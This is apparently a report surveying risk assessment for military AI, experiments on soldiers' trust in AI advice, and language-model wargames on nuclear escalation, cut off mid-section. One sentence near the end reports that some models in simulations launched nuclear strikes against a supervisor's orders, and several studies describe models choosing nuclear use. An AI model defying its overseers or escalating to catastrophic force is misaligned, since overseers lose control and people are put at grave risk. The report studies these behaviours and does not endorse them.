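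Fault trees need failure rates and, above all, a complete set of branches. The tree above has no branch for a warning that didn't come from a sensor, such as the one in November 1979, when a training scenario running on computers at the American warning centre made it look as though a huge Soviet attack was under way. A tree for one event can also leave out another. A stricter filter may discard a real attack, so a planner would need a second tree for missed attacks, and would have to decide how many false warnings to accept to avoid missing one.

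### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Puscas attributes the two incidents to a mix of causes rather than a failure of the system itself. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, the displays were confusing, and the crews had too little training. People had discovered during operational training that the system could mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to the training protocols. The operators had trusted the system, and investigators did not find them negligent.

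A fault tree can include all of this once someone knows about it, but building one leads analysts to look for broken parts. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a loss of control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for complicated systems, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as the destruction of a friendly aircraft, and then diagrams who controls what. In the Patriot case, the computer controls the launcher, the operator controls the computer through the veto, and the Army controls the operator through training and procedures. Each controller needs feedback from the level below. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command, as when the operator doesn't veto a shot at a friendly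 aircraft. A controller may also give a command when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.

The last step is to ask why a competent person would do that. The operator has ten seconds to think, and may believe the computer is right because the display shows no reason for doubt. One level up, the Army may believe its training is adequate because reports of misclassification never reached the people who write the protocols. These explanations suggest remedies such as a clearer display, a longer veto period and a rule that someone must answer each report, rather than a more accurate launcher.

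STPA takes a lot of time from people who know how the organisation works, including its shortcuts. It can identify hundreds of possible unsafe commands without estimating their probabilities, so an assessor still has to decide which ones matter. To study strategic effects, the analyst also has to draw two control structures, one for each state, and most of the rival's is guesswork. The drawing may still be useful. For example, if it shows no channel through which one navy could tell the other within minutes that a launch was a malfunction, the analyst can argue for a hotline without knowing anything about the rival's software.

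### Scenarios and horizon scanning

Scenarios describe how an incident could unfold, so that planners can ask what they would do at each point. In one of several that Puscas gives, a reconnaissance drone's vision software fails near a disputed border, over a cluttered landscape of lakes, mountains and villages, and the drone crosses into the neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. In another, an air-defence system around a military base mistakes a glare on the horizon for a missile attack and begins launching interceptors after eight seconds. Other states' warning systems detect the interceptors, and those states may order a counter-attack.

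The method needs imagination and a varied group of people, including some who know the rival's politics. It is one of the few ways to shrink the $N+1$ entry in Kaplan and Garrick's list, which covers everything nobody has thought of. But each added detail tends to make a story feel more likely, even though extra detail can only make the story less likely. Most of the interceptor scenario describes the mistake about the glare, while the path to war depends mainly on whether another state would confuse interceptors with an attack on itself. A planner should spend more time on that link, perhaps by asking radar engineers how similar the two look on radar.

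In horizon scanning, which comes earlier, a team regularly searches research papers, patents, company announcements and procurement notices for signs of something new. GC REAIM suggests giving this job to its proposed expert network. The team will report many things that turn out not to matter, and after a while officials may stop reading. Scanning works better if officials agree beforehand on what would make them act. For example, they might order a full assessment of missile warning as soon as any state announces that it has connected a language model to its early-warning data. Secrecy limits scanning too, above all for nuclear command.

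### Testing before use

Tests provide the failure rates used in a fault tree. Developers usually test the parts in a laboratory, and soldiers then try the complete system in realistic conditions. Puscas considers this sequence unsuitable for systems that keep learning, because a system that passed may have changed a year later. Armed forces also connect AI to older equipment, which can create new faults where the two connect.

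To show with 95 per cent confidence that software fails less than once in 10,000 warnings, a tester has to run about 30,000 realistic warnings without a failure. If the developer then updates the model, the tester strictly has to start again. GC REAIM wants forces to repeat validation after significant updates, which is sensible but could be very expensive. The evidence for the human part of the system will always be weaker, because computers can run 30,000 simulated warnings overnight but officers can't work through that many.

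Even a thousand simulated attacks based on last year's exercises are little help in predicting how software will perform against a rival who has changed tactics or learned to deceive it. Red teams, who play the attacker, can find some of the weaknesses these tests miss, but they have to guess what the rival knows.

Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that governments racing against a rival may also cut testing short. An assessor who looks only at the software will miss that pressure.

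### Invented precision and interested assessors

Critics of structured assessment can point out that it makes guesses look precise. A busy minister may remember the 63 per cent from the fault tree and forget that the inputs were made up. Suppose the planner admits that the filter may pass anything from 1 to 3 per cent of false warnings, and that officers may miss anything from 10 to 90 per cent of those it passes. The chance of at least one false warning reaching the leader in ten years is then somewhere between 10 and 93 per cent, a range so wide that it is almost useless as a forecast.

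Structured risk assessment is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting war. Suppose a filter screens out some false warnings and officers check the rest. If the officers now miss more than 20 per cent of the false warnings that reach them, practice that cuts their miss rate to 10 per cent does more good than halving the share that the filter lets through. This is true however many false warnings there are and whatever share the filter now lets through. If the two improvements cost about the same, the planner only has to find out whether the officers' miss rate is above or below 20 per cent. A forecast that gives a single probability for the whole path to war doesn't show which step to fix.

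Secrecy is harder to get around. Canada requires its civilian agencies to publish their assessments of automated systems, but an armed force that published its miss rates could help its enemies decide when to attack. Assessors with security clearance can work from secret data about their own side but not about the rival's, so any assessment of a crisis has to rely on intelligence estimates for the rival's side. Governments could exchange lists of actions that their warning systems are likely to misread, such as certain rocket tests, without revealing how often or why. Even that requires some trust, since a rival could use the list to cause confusion on purpose.

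Supporters of early limits worry that assessment will become an excuse for delay. A government that wants to keep a system can commission another study while its forces come to depend on the system. Governments can partly address this by deciding, before an assessment starts, what will happen if it misses its deadline. For example, a maintenance tool could go ahead, but anything that feeds a nuclear warning centre would stay switched off. GC REAIM wants compulsory risk classification from the design stage, along with obligations to terminate. These requirements will only have force if governments say in advance which result would end a project. Without that commitment, supporters of early limits seem right to be suspicious.

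The most awkward problem is who should assess the risks. Persi Paoli and colleagues would put steering committees and ethics boards inside defence institutions, which have the necessary access but also want the systems. On the civilian side, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance by AI developers won't be enough, and ask large companies to make it safer for outsiders to evaluate their models independently. There is little reason to expect armed forces to judge themselves better than companies do.

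Governments could give the job to assessors with security clearance who report to a legislature or a national auditor, and whose careers don't depend on the force that uses the system. They would need the power to design the tests as well as read the results, because a command that runs a warning centre could pick easy cases if it chose the twenty planted warnings itself.

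## Does AI advice make people more willing to escalate?

In the false-warning calculation, the danger depended heavily on how often officers accept a machine's mistake. Researchers have begun to measure this in experiments with soldiers, and the two newest suggest that soldiers doubt AI advice more than researchers who study automation bias have assumed.

How much officers trust AI doesn't settle whether it makes escalation more likely. An officer who distrusts the software may still start a fight because sending drones puts no crew at risk. A government that starts more fights may also drop more of them without retaliating, because it has lost only a machine. Writers on military AI often treat trust, readiness to use force and retaliation as the same thing, but the evidence on them points in different directions.

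### Soldiers and targeting software

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and asked Israeli military personnel to judge proposed strikes (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The abstract of their July paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports 2,015 participants across two experiments (reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

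In Shereshevsky's study, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was clearest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice that can persist even when the advice is good, but no evidence of automation bias.

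It is hard to tell whether this reluctance was justified, because the difference in approval rates shows that the source of the advice mattered, but not which group judged the strikes better. Distrusting the software will save lives if it is less accurate than the analysts, but will lead to more deaths if it is more accurate.

Shereshevsky writes that the gap closed when participants saw more detailed information, but according to the abstract it only narrowed. The abstract presents this as a benefit of "explainable AI", and it may be one, but a good explanation can also make a bad recommendation persuasive. An experiment that included some wrong targets with convincing explanations would show which effect is stronger.

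One commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Another, who had read the full paper, noted that vengeful feelings towards the enemy were associated with higher approval rates, which suggests that some of the willingness to strike comes from the person and has little to do with the adviser.

Shereshevsky worries more about how many targets AI generates than about how much officers trust it. In his illustration, a human team might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approve 80 per cent of the human team's targets and only 40 per cent of the software's, the number of approved strikes still rises from 80 to about 7,300. Each strike is another chance to hit something that a third country can't ignore. His argument is theoretical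 and he offers no data, but it shows why officers' scepticism may do little to limit escalation.

### Cadets who could check the answer

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, used a task with right answers, so they could count mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

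Cadets switched after a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill may also explain it. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should account for part of this effect, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years later than the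 public, when people knew more about AI.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45 per cent of the public's. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and kept the same answer would count as averse. This affects the automation-bias figures much less, because they count people who changed their answer.

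Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it would be in service if the description were true. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers had made accuracy random. The cadets were relying on a description that, in real procurement, the manufacturer may write.

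An earlier study suggests that a little training could even backfire. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on the aircraft task, and the West Point comparison group came from this survey. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to over-trust it, and the over-trust levelled off among the best informed. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the result for the best informed probably rests on few real experts. If the pattern holds for officers, a one-day course on AI might leave them more prone to over-trust it than no course would.

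The false-warning calculation rests on the assumption that officers grow complacent as software improves, and some evidence supports this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice at West Point was wrong about half the time, so the 8 per cent may be too low for the best systems of late 2026. That figure also excludes officers who fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which the experiment couldn't test.

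Distrust of a system can also start a crisis. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake and accepted an incorrect identification. Training that only tells officers to be more sceptical would make errors like the Patriot crews' less likely but errors like the *Vincennes* crew's more likely.

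### Readiness to use force

Participants in the two new experiments were not asked whether to go to war with another state, and the evidence on that question is older and much more limited. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) observed that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions, and that most of it came from wargames.

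RAND ran one of the first wargames on AI and escalation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Players handled a future crisis that set China against the United States and its Asian allies, with autonomous systems on both sides. They changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, much as a government might raise an alert level. The speed of the systems also led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

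Few people would have thought of an autonomy setting as a diplomatic signal, and a rival might not notice it, since satellite images don't show software settings. A single game with no comparison group can't show that the crisis would have stayed calmer without AI. Wong and colleagues called for more games at both the operational and strategic levels.

The 2023 CSIS experiment compared two groups that were told different things about a rival's AI. In the first round, the groups were about equally forceful on average, but players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest available responses ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who didn't know favoured the middle of the scale, which accounted for 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group. CSIS interprets this as probing, in which players push a little to find out what the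 rival can do. That would be a path to escalation, because the rival can't tell a probe from an opening move. However, with only 29 players making three choices each, a handful of people could have produced the pattern.

A Taiwan wargame suggests that an AI that is too cautious could invite attack. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by people and one run by AI. The AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, and the China team attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands to prepare for an invasion. The same team backed down against the human council, which seemed readier to fight.

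The obvious explanation is that restraint invited attack, as deterrence theorists would expect. But this was only one match-up, and the players on the China team were Americans guessing how Beijing would behave. The result is still a reason to doubt tests that score advice by how peaceful it sounds, because mild advice can make war more likely if a rival learns to expect it.

### When the loss is a machine

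The evidence on retaliation is better and more reassuring. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals play nearly identical crises in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. In some games the aircraft was a drone, and in others it had a crew. Players who lost a drone escalated less than those who lost a crewed aircraft, as he explains in War on the Rocks. He then checked the result with a survey experiment.

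A real case supports Lin-Greenberg's result. In June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. President Trump said afterwards that he had stopped a retaliatory strike because killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. By his account, however, he stopped it only ten minutes before it was due.

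Lower retaliation per incident doesn't mean fewer wars. In an earlier version of the paper, Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Wargame of Drones*, argued that drones make states use force more often while helping to limit escalation once a crisis has begun. To see how these effects combine, suppose that losing a crewed aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of starting a wider fight and losing a drone has a 2 per cent chance. If a state loses $n$ drones in place of one crewed aircraft, the chance of at least one wider fight is

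$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

With five drones this is 9.6 per cent, slightly lower than with the crewed aircraft, but with six it rises to 11.4 per cent, which is higher. So even a fivefold drop in the danger of each incident is cancelled out if states become careless enough with their drones. The wargames begin after an aircraft has been lost, so they help estimate the 2 and 10 per cent figures but not $n$.

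$n$ may grow because a government will risk a drone where it wouldn't risk a pilot, and its rival, expecting little retaliation, shoots more readily. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later book on how drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Extra rungs give leaders more places to stop, but they also let both sides get used to shooting at each other. One side may eventually hit a drone that the other considers special, or a crewed aircraft that it mistook for a drone.

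The same restraint can weaken deterrence. Wong and colleagues concluded from their game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. That makes sense if a crewed ship deters partly because an attacker knows that killing the sailors will bring a response. A government that replaces the ship with drones to avoid escalation may make an attack more tempting.

These results concern the absence of a crew, not the use of AI. A person was flying the drones in Lin-Greenberg's study, so everyone knew that somebody had decided to send them. If an autonomous weapon crosses a border, the other side has to guess whether anyone intended it to. The restraint also came from the side that lost the machine. If the drone had killed people before it went down, the other side would have a reason to retaliate, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it would be more forgiving because a machine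 had killed them.

### A threat that a computer would carry out

AI might also make threats in a crisis more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small territory may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal and the leader can always back down. Giving a computer orders to launch removes that chance to back down, which deterrence theorists compare to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The Soviet Union came close to this with its Dead Hand system, which would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership.

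*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), first released as the 2025 preprint *Out of the Loop*, tested whether a threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically works on the people it is meant to deter. British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia. In one version Russia's AI would launch automatically when it detected the NATO attack, and in the other humans kept control of the launch. Intelligence agencies confirmed the order in both versions.

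| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier if NATO attacked? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 per cent either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

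The second survey used milder wording, leaving out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

Oddly, the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought it no more likely to end in a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and so backed down to avoid the worst case. MPs might also find it easier to justify backing down to voters when the threat was unprecedented and run by a computer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Each MP also saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing and answered accordingly, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that defends this kind of design.

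Automating a nuclear threat can raise the risk of nuclear use even though people who face the more frightening threat choose less force. The risk depends on both how often the target defies the threat and how often the threat is then carried out. Suppose the target defies a human leader's threat 60 per cent of the time, and the leader carries it out in 5 per cent of those cases. The risk is $0.60 \times 0.05$, or 3 per cent. If an automated system cuts defiance to 50 per cent but launches 90 per cent of the time when it is defied, the risk is 45 per cent. Defiance would have to fall to about 3 per cent to leave the risk unchanged, whereas support for defiance among the MPs fell by nine percentage points. Schwartz and Horowitz call the strategy extremely dangerous and don't recommend it, but they worry that a reckless government might notice that it works.

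Real governments would also find it harder to make the threat credible than the experiment implies. Participants were told as fact that Russia had switched the system on. A real rival would have to convince foreign intelligence services that its software had no hidden override, even though it would have strong reasons to keep one.

### Who can stand in for a leader

Almost none of the participants in these experiments have ever had to decide whether to go to war. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, each pair run on the public and an elite group, which found that the two groups generally respond to a change in the scenario in the same way. Other studies find large gaps between the groups in baseline support for using nuclear weapons. A public survey is therefore a fair guide to whether automation makes a threat more frightening, but a poor guide to how many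 ministers would give in to it.

Even the direction of an effect found among the public may not hold for politicians. The British public found the automated threat more believable in two surveys, but the MPs didn't. If Schwartz and Horowitz had stopped after the second survey, their finding would have been larger and neater, but apparently misleading about politicians.

The best stand-in for a real decision-maker depends on the decision. West Point cadets, with an average age of about 23, are a weak substitute for a president but a reasonable one for the lieutenant who will check an AI's identification of an aircraft. They were also volunteers, and 45 per cent of the 529 invited finished the survey, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks. The Israeli participants resembled the people who use such systems even more closely, but their country was at war, which may have influenced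 their answers as much as the software did.

Unlike students, experienced officials understand how a crisis meeting works. But their experience may also mislead them, because they gained most of it before AI advisers could draft a war plan in seconds. CSIS concedes that experts tend to get things wrong and may not see change coming, and it wanted more players from outside the United States. In nearly all of this research, most participants came from the United States and friendly countries, while the theories concern rivals such as Russia and China, whose officers may trust machines more or less than Western officers do.

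Surveys also leave out the arguments within a government. A sceptical colleague might catch the wrong recommendation that one officer in twelve accepts, but might not speak up if a confident general quotes the AI.

The most direct test would put officials in a simulated crisis with another nuclear power and give them the same recommendation to strike. Half would receive it from a current AI adviser they could question, and half from a human adviser. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for the strike from 40 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 170 decisions in each group. If teams of five made the decisions, that would take 1,700 officials, compared with the 29 people in the CSIS games. Partly because of cost, some researchers now have language models play the officials and compare the models' choices with those of human experts.

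## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

Researchers can run a language model through the same simulated crisis a thousand times overnight, whereas experienced officials are hard to recruit. Since 2024 they have collected several hundred thousand decisions from models this way. The models escalate at least some of the time in almost every study, but how much depends heavily on how the researchers designed the game. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear strike in nearly every run of one test and in under 2 per cent of its answers in another.

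### How to build a test

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that others have since reused. One language model plays eight nations, each named after a colour and given a short history and a set of aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation writes private reasoning, chooses up to three actions from a menu of 27 and may send messages. The menu ranges from trade agreements through cyberattacks to nuclear attack. A second model then describes the consequences, which the nations read before the next day. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used a similar set-up with six nations and 30 actions.

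To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels and gave level $x$ a score of

$$2^x - 4, \quad x = 1, \dots, 6.$$

A peace move therefore scores −2, an ordinary action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. The scale is a judgement, and it affects the results. Thirty peace moves would cancel out one nuclear attack, so an average score can be low even when it includes a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues also report how often each kind of action occurred, which avoids this problem.

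Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to peace in one run and war in the next. Researchers therefore repeat each game. Rivera and colleagues ran every combination of model and starting scenario ten times, which is enough to compare averages but not to rule out rare disasters. If a model started a nuclear war in one game out of 20, a set of ten games would include no nuclear war about 60 per cent of the time.

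### The 2024 results

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each game began either in a calm world, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the 14 days. They also built up their armed forces, even in the calm world. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the calm world rose from about 10 to 26, although most of the other increases between the first and last days were not statistically significant.

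GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm world, only 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but the eight nations took nearly 600 actions per game, so there were an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

These games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team advised the president on how to respond and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to respond again. GPT-3.5, GPT-4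 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams in the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. Some of the differences favoured restraint. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for targeting. Among teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 65 per cent of the human teams turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73 to 86 per cent of the simulated ones, though the margins of error overlap.

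The simulated discussions were less convincing than the decisions. Team members rarely disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the prompt described all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to rehearse a crisis with a particular foreign leader could therefore see much the same behavior whichever leader it described.

### Advice by multiple choice

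Long games are slow to repeat for each new model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) instead had seven models choose between written courses of action. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, and varying the countries in them produced 66,473 questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force most readily, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained.

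The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only options were to use force or not, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. If two rivals consulted the same model in the same dispute, it might recommend force to only one of them.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, applied the method to nuclear policy. They put 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each, for about 380,000 answers. Half of the 151 underlying scenarios concern escalation, and offer a choice between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common.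 The share of answers that chose either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models' answers here also varied with the country they advised, but in a different way. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest figure for any country. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier benchmark, since a country with strong conventional forces has less need to make nuclear threats. Some of the differences follow real policy. In a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias.

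The models' low consistency is more worrying. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that proposes a nuclear threat once in five attempts would pass a single-run test 80 per cent of the time. Staff who already wanted a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model suggested one, then present that answer as independent support.

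Neither benchmark has correct answers or human answers to compare with. The models might be more warlike than a foreign ministry, or less.

### Two leaders and a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) went back to long games and used stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that side that it was an accident.

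At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

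GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six games. The difference in nuclear use is unlikely to be due to chance. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the scenarios may also have contributed. The difference in win rates is less certain, because results at least this lopsided would occur about 6 per cent of the time if deadlines had no effect.

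Some of the aggression was written into the instructions. One side's leader had a reputation for taking risks, and in some scenarios a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. A cautious official given the same instructions might also play more boldly than usual. Payne's games had no human players, so we can't tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the instructions.

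Students' choices also became more severe over time in a milder setting. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with American MBA students in three geopolitical simulations and one about a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so rising severity alone does not show that something is wrong with a model. The comparison is limited because each country's decisions came from one group of students who were not running a real government.

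### One model in three games

GPT-5.2 took part in three tests of nuclear decision-making published in 2026 and behaved differently in each, so model generation cannot fully explain the differences between studies. The third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models for a single move at the end of a board game.

| Test | GPT-5.2's role | What a nuclear strike does | Nuclear use |
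|---|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game | Wins at once, with no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Leader facing another nuclear power | May win, but the rival can strike back | 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Adviser to a real country | Nothing, because the test ends with the answer | Under 2% of escalation answers |

The percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Even so, the gap between the two advisers is very large.

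**The cost of a strike.** Suppose winning is worth $V$, the chance of winning without nuclear weapons is $w$, and a strike wins for certain but carries a cost $C$. A strike is the better choice when

$$V - C > wV, \quad \text{that is, when } C < (1-w)V.$$

In Touchent's game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and the prompt tells the model that its leaders expect it to win. The prompt mentions no civilians or retaliation, so $C$ is zero unless the model considers a drawback that the prompt leaves out, as some did. When their side was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Claude launched in 8 per cent of the runs in which its reasoning used moral words and 65 per cent of those in which it didn't.

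Because the prompt leaves out casualties and retaliation, the test is better at detecting restraint than recklessness. The prompt gives a model no reason to decline victory, so a refusal reflects something other than the prompt. A model that launches may be dangerous, or it may have followed the rules of a game in which nobody dies. To tell which, researchers would have to add both to the prompt and see how quickly the launches stopped.

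How aggressive a model looks can depend on the options it is given. One question in the 2025 benchmark asked whether a country in a border dispute should accept the existing treaty or occupy the area. Most diplomats would want to do something in between. When Jensen and colleagues added a middle option to questions like this, such as a threat of force, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually chose it and no longer looked like one of the most aggressive models.

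The 2026 benchmark tested this more directly by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. Two experts could match most of the alternatives the models proposed to one of the original options, so leaving out "None of the above" probably does not badly distort the escalation figures. On arms control, models rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing more often, in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating with conditions. A model that refuses to cooperate when given only those two options may therefore cooperate if it can attach conditions.

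Letting models answer in their own words avoids limiting them to a fixed list of actions, but makes their answers much harder to score. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for free-text advice to a president in a simulated Taiwan crisis. They used software to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. Each model's advice varied more than differences in phrasing could explain. Multiple-choice questions alone therefore don't explain the inconsistency, but this method can't show whether the free-text advice was more aggressive.

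**Wording.** Shrivastava and colleagues also turned off the randomness in the models' output and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording changed the advice more than randomness had. The effect of an instruction can also be hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues told the simulated teams that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last.

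Newer models are not reliably less likely to escalate. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' games. However, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that stronger reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic behaviour in 14,400 simulations run by Xu and colleagues. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some of the 12 models in that study launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Model size does not reliably predict escalation either. In the 2025 benchmark, the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended force far more often than the large one. In Touchent's game, when their side was losing, the smallest Claude model launched in 10 per cent of runs and the two larger ones in at least 90 per cent.

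A ministry therefore can't infer much about a new model from its predecessor, or from a ranking in somebody else's game.

### What simple changes did

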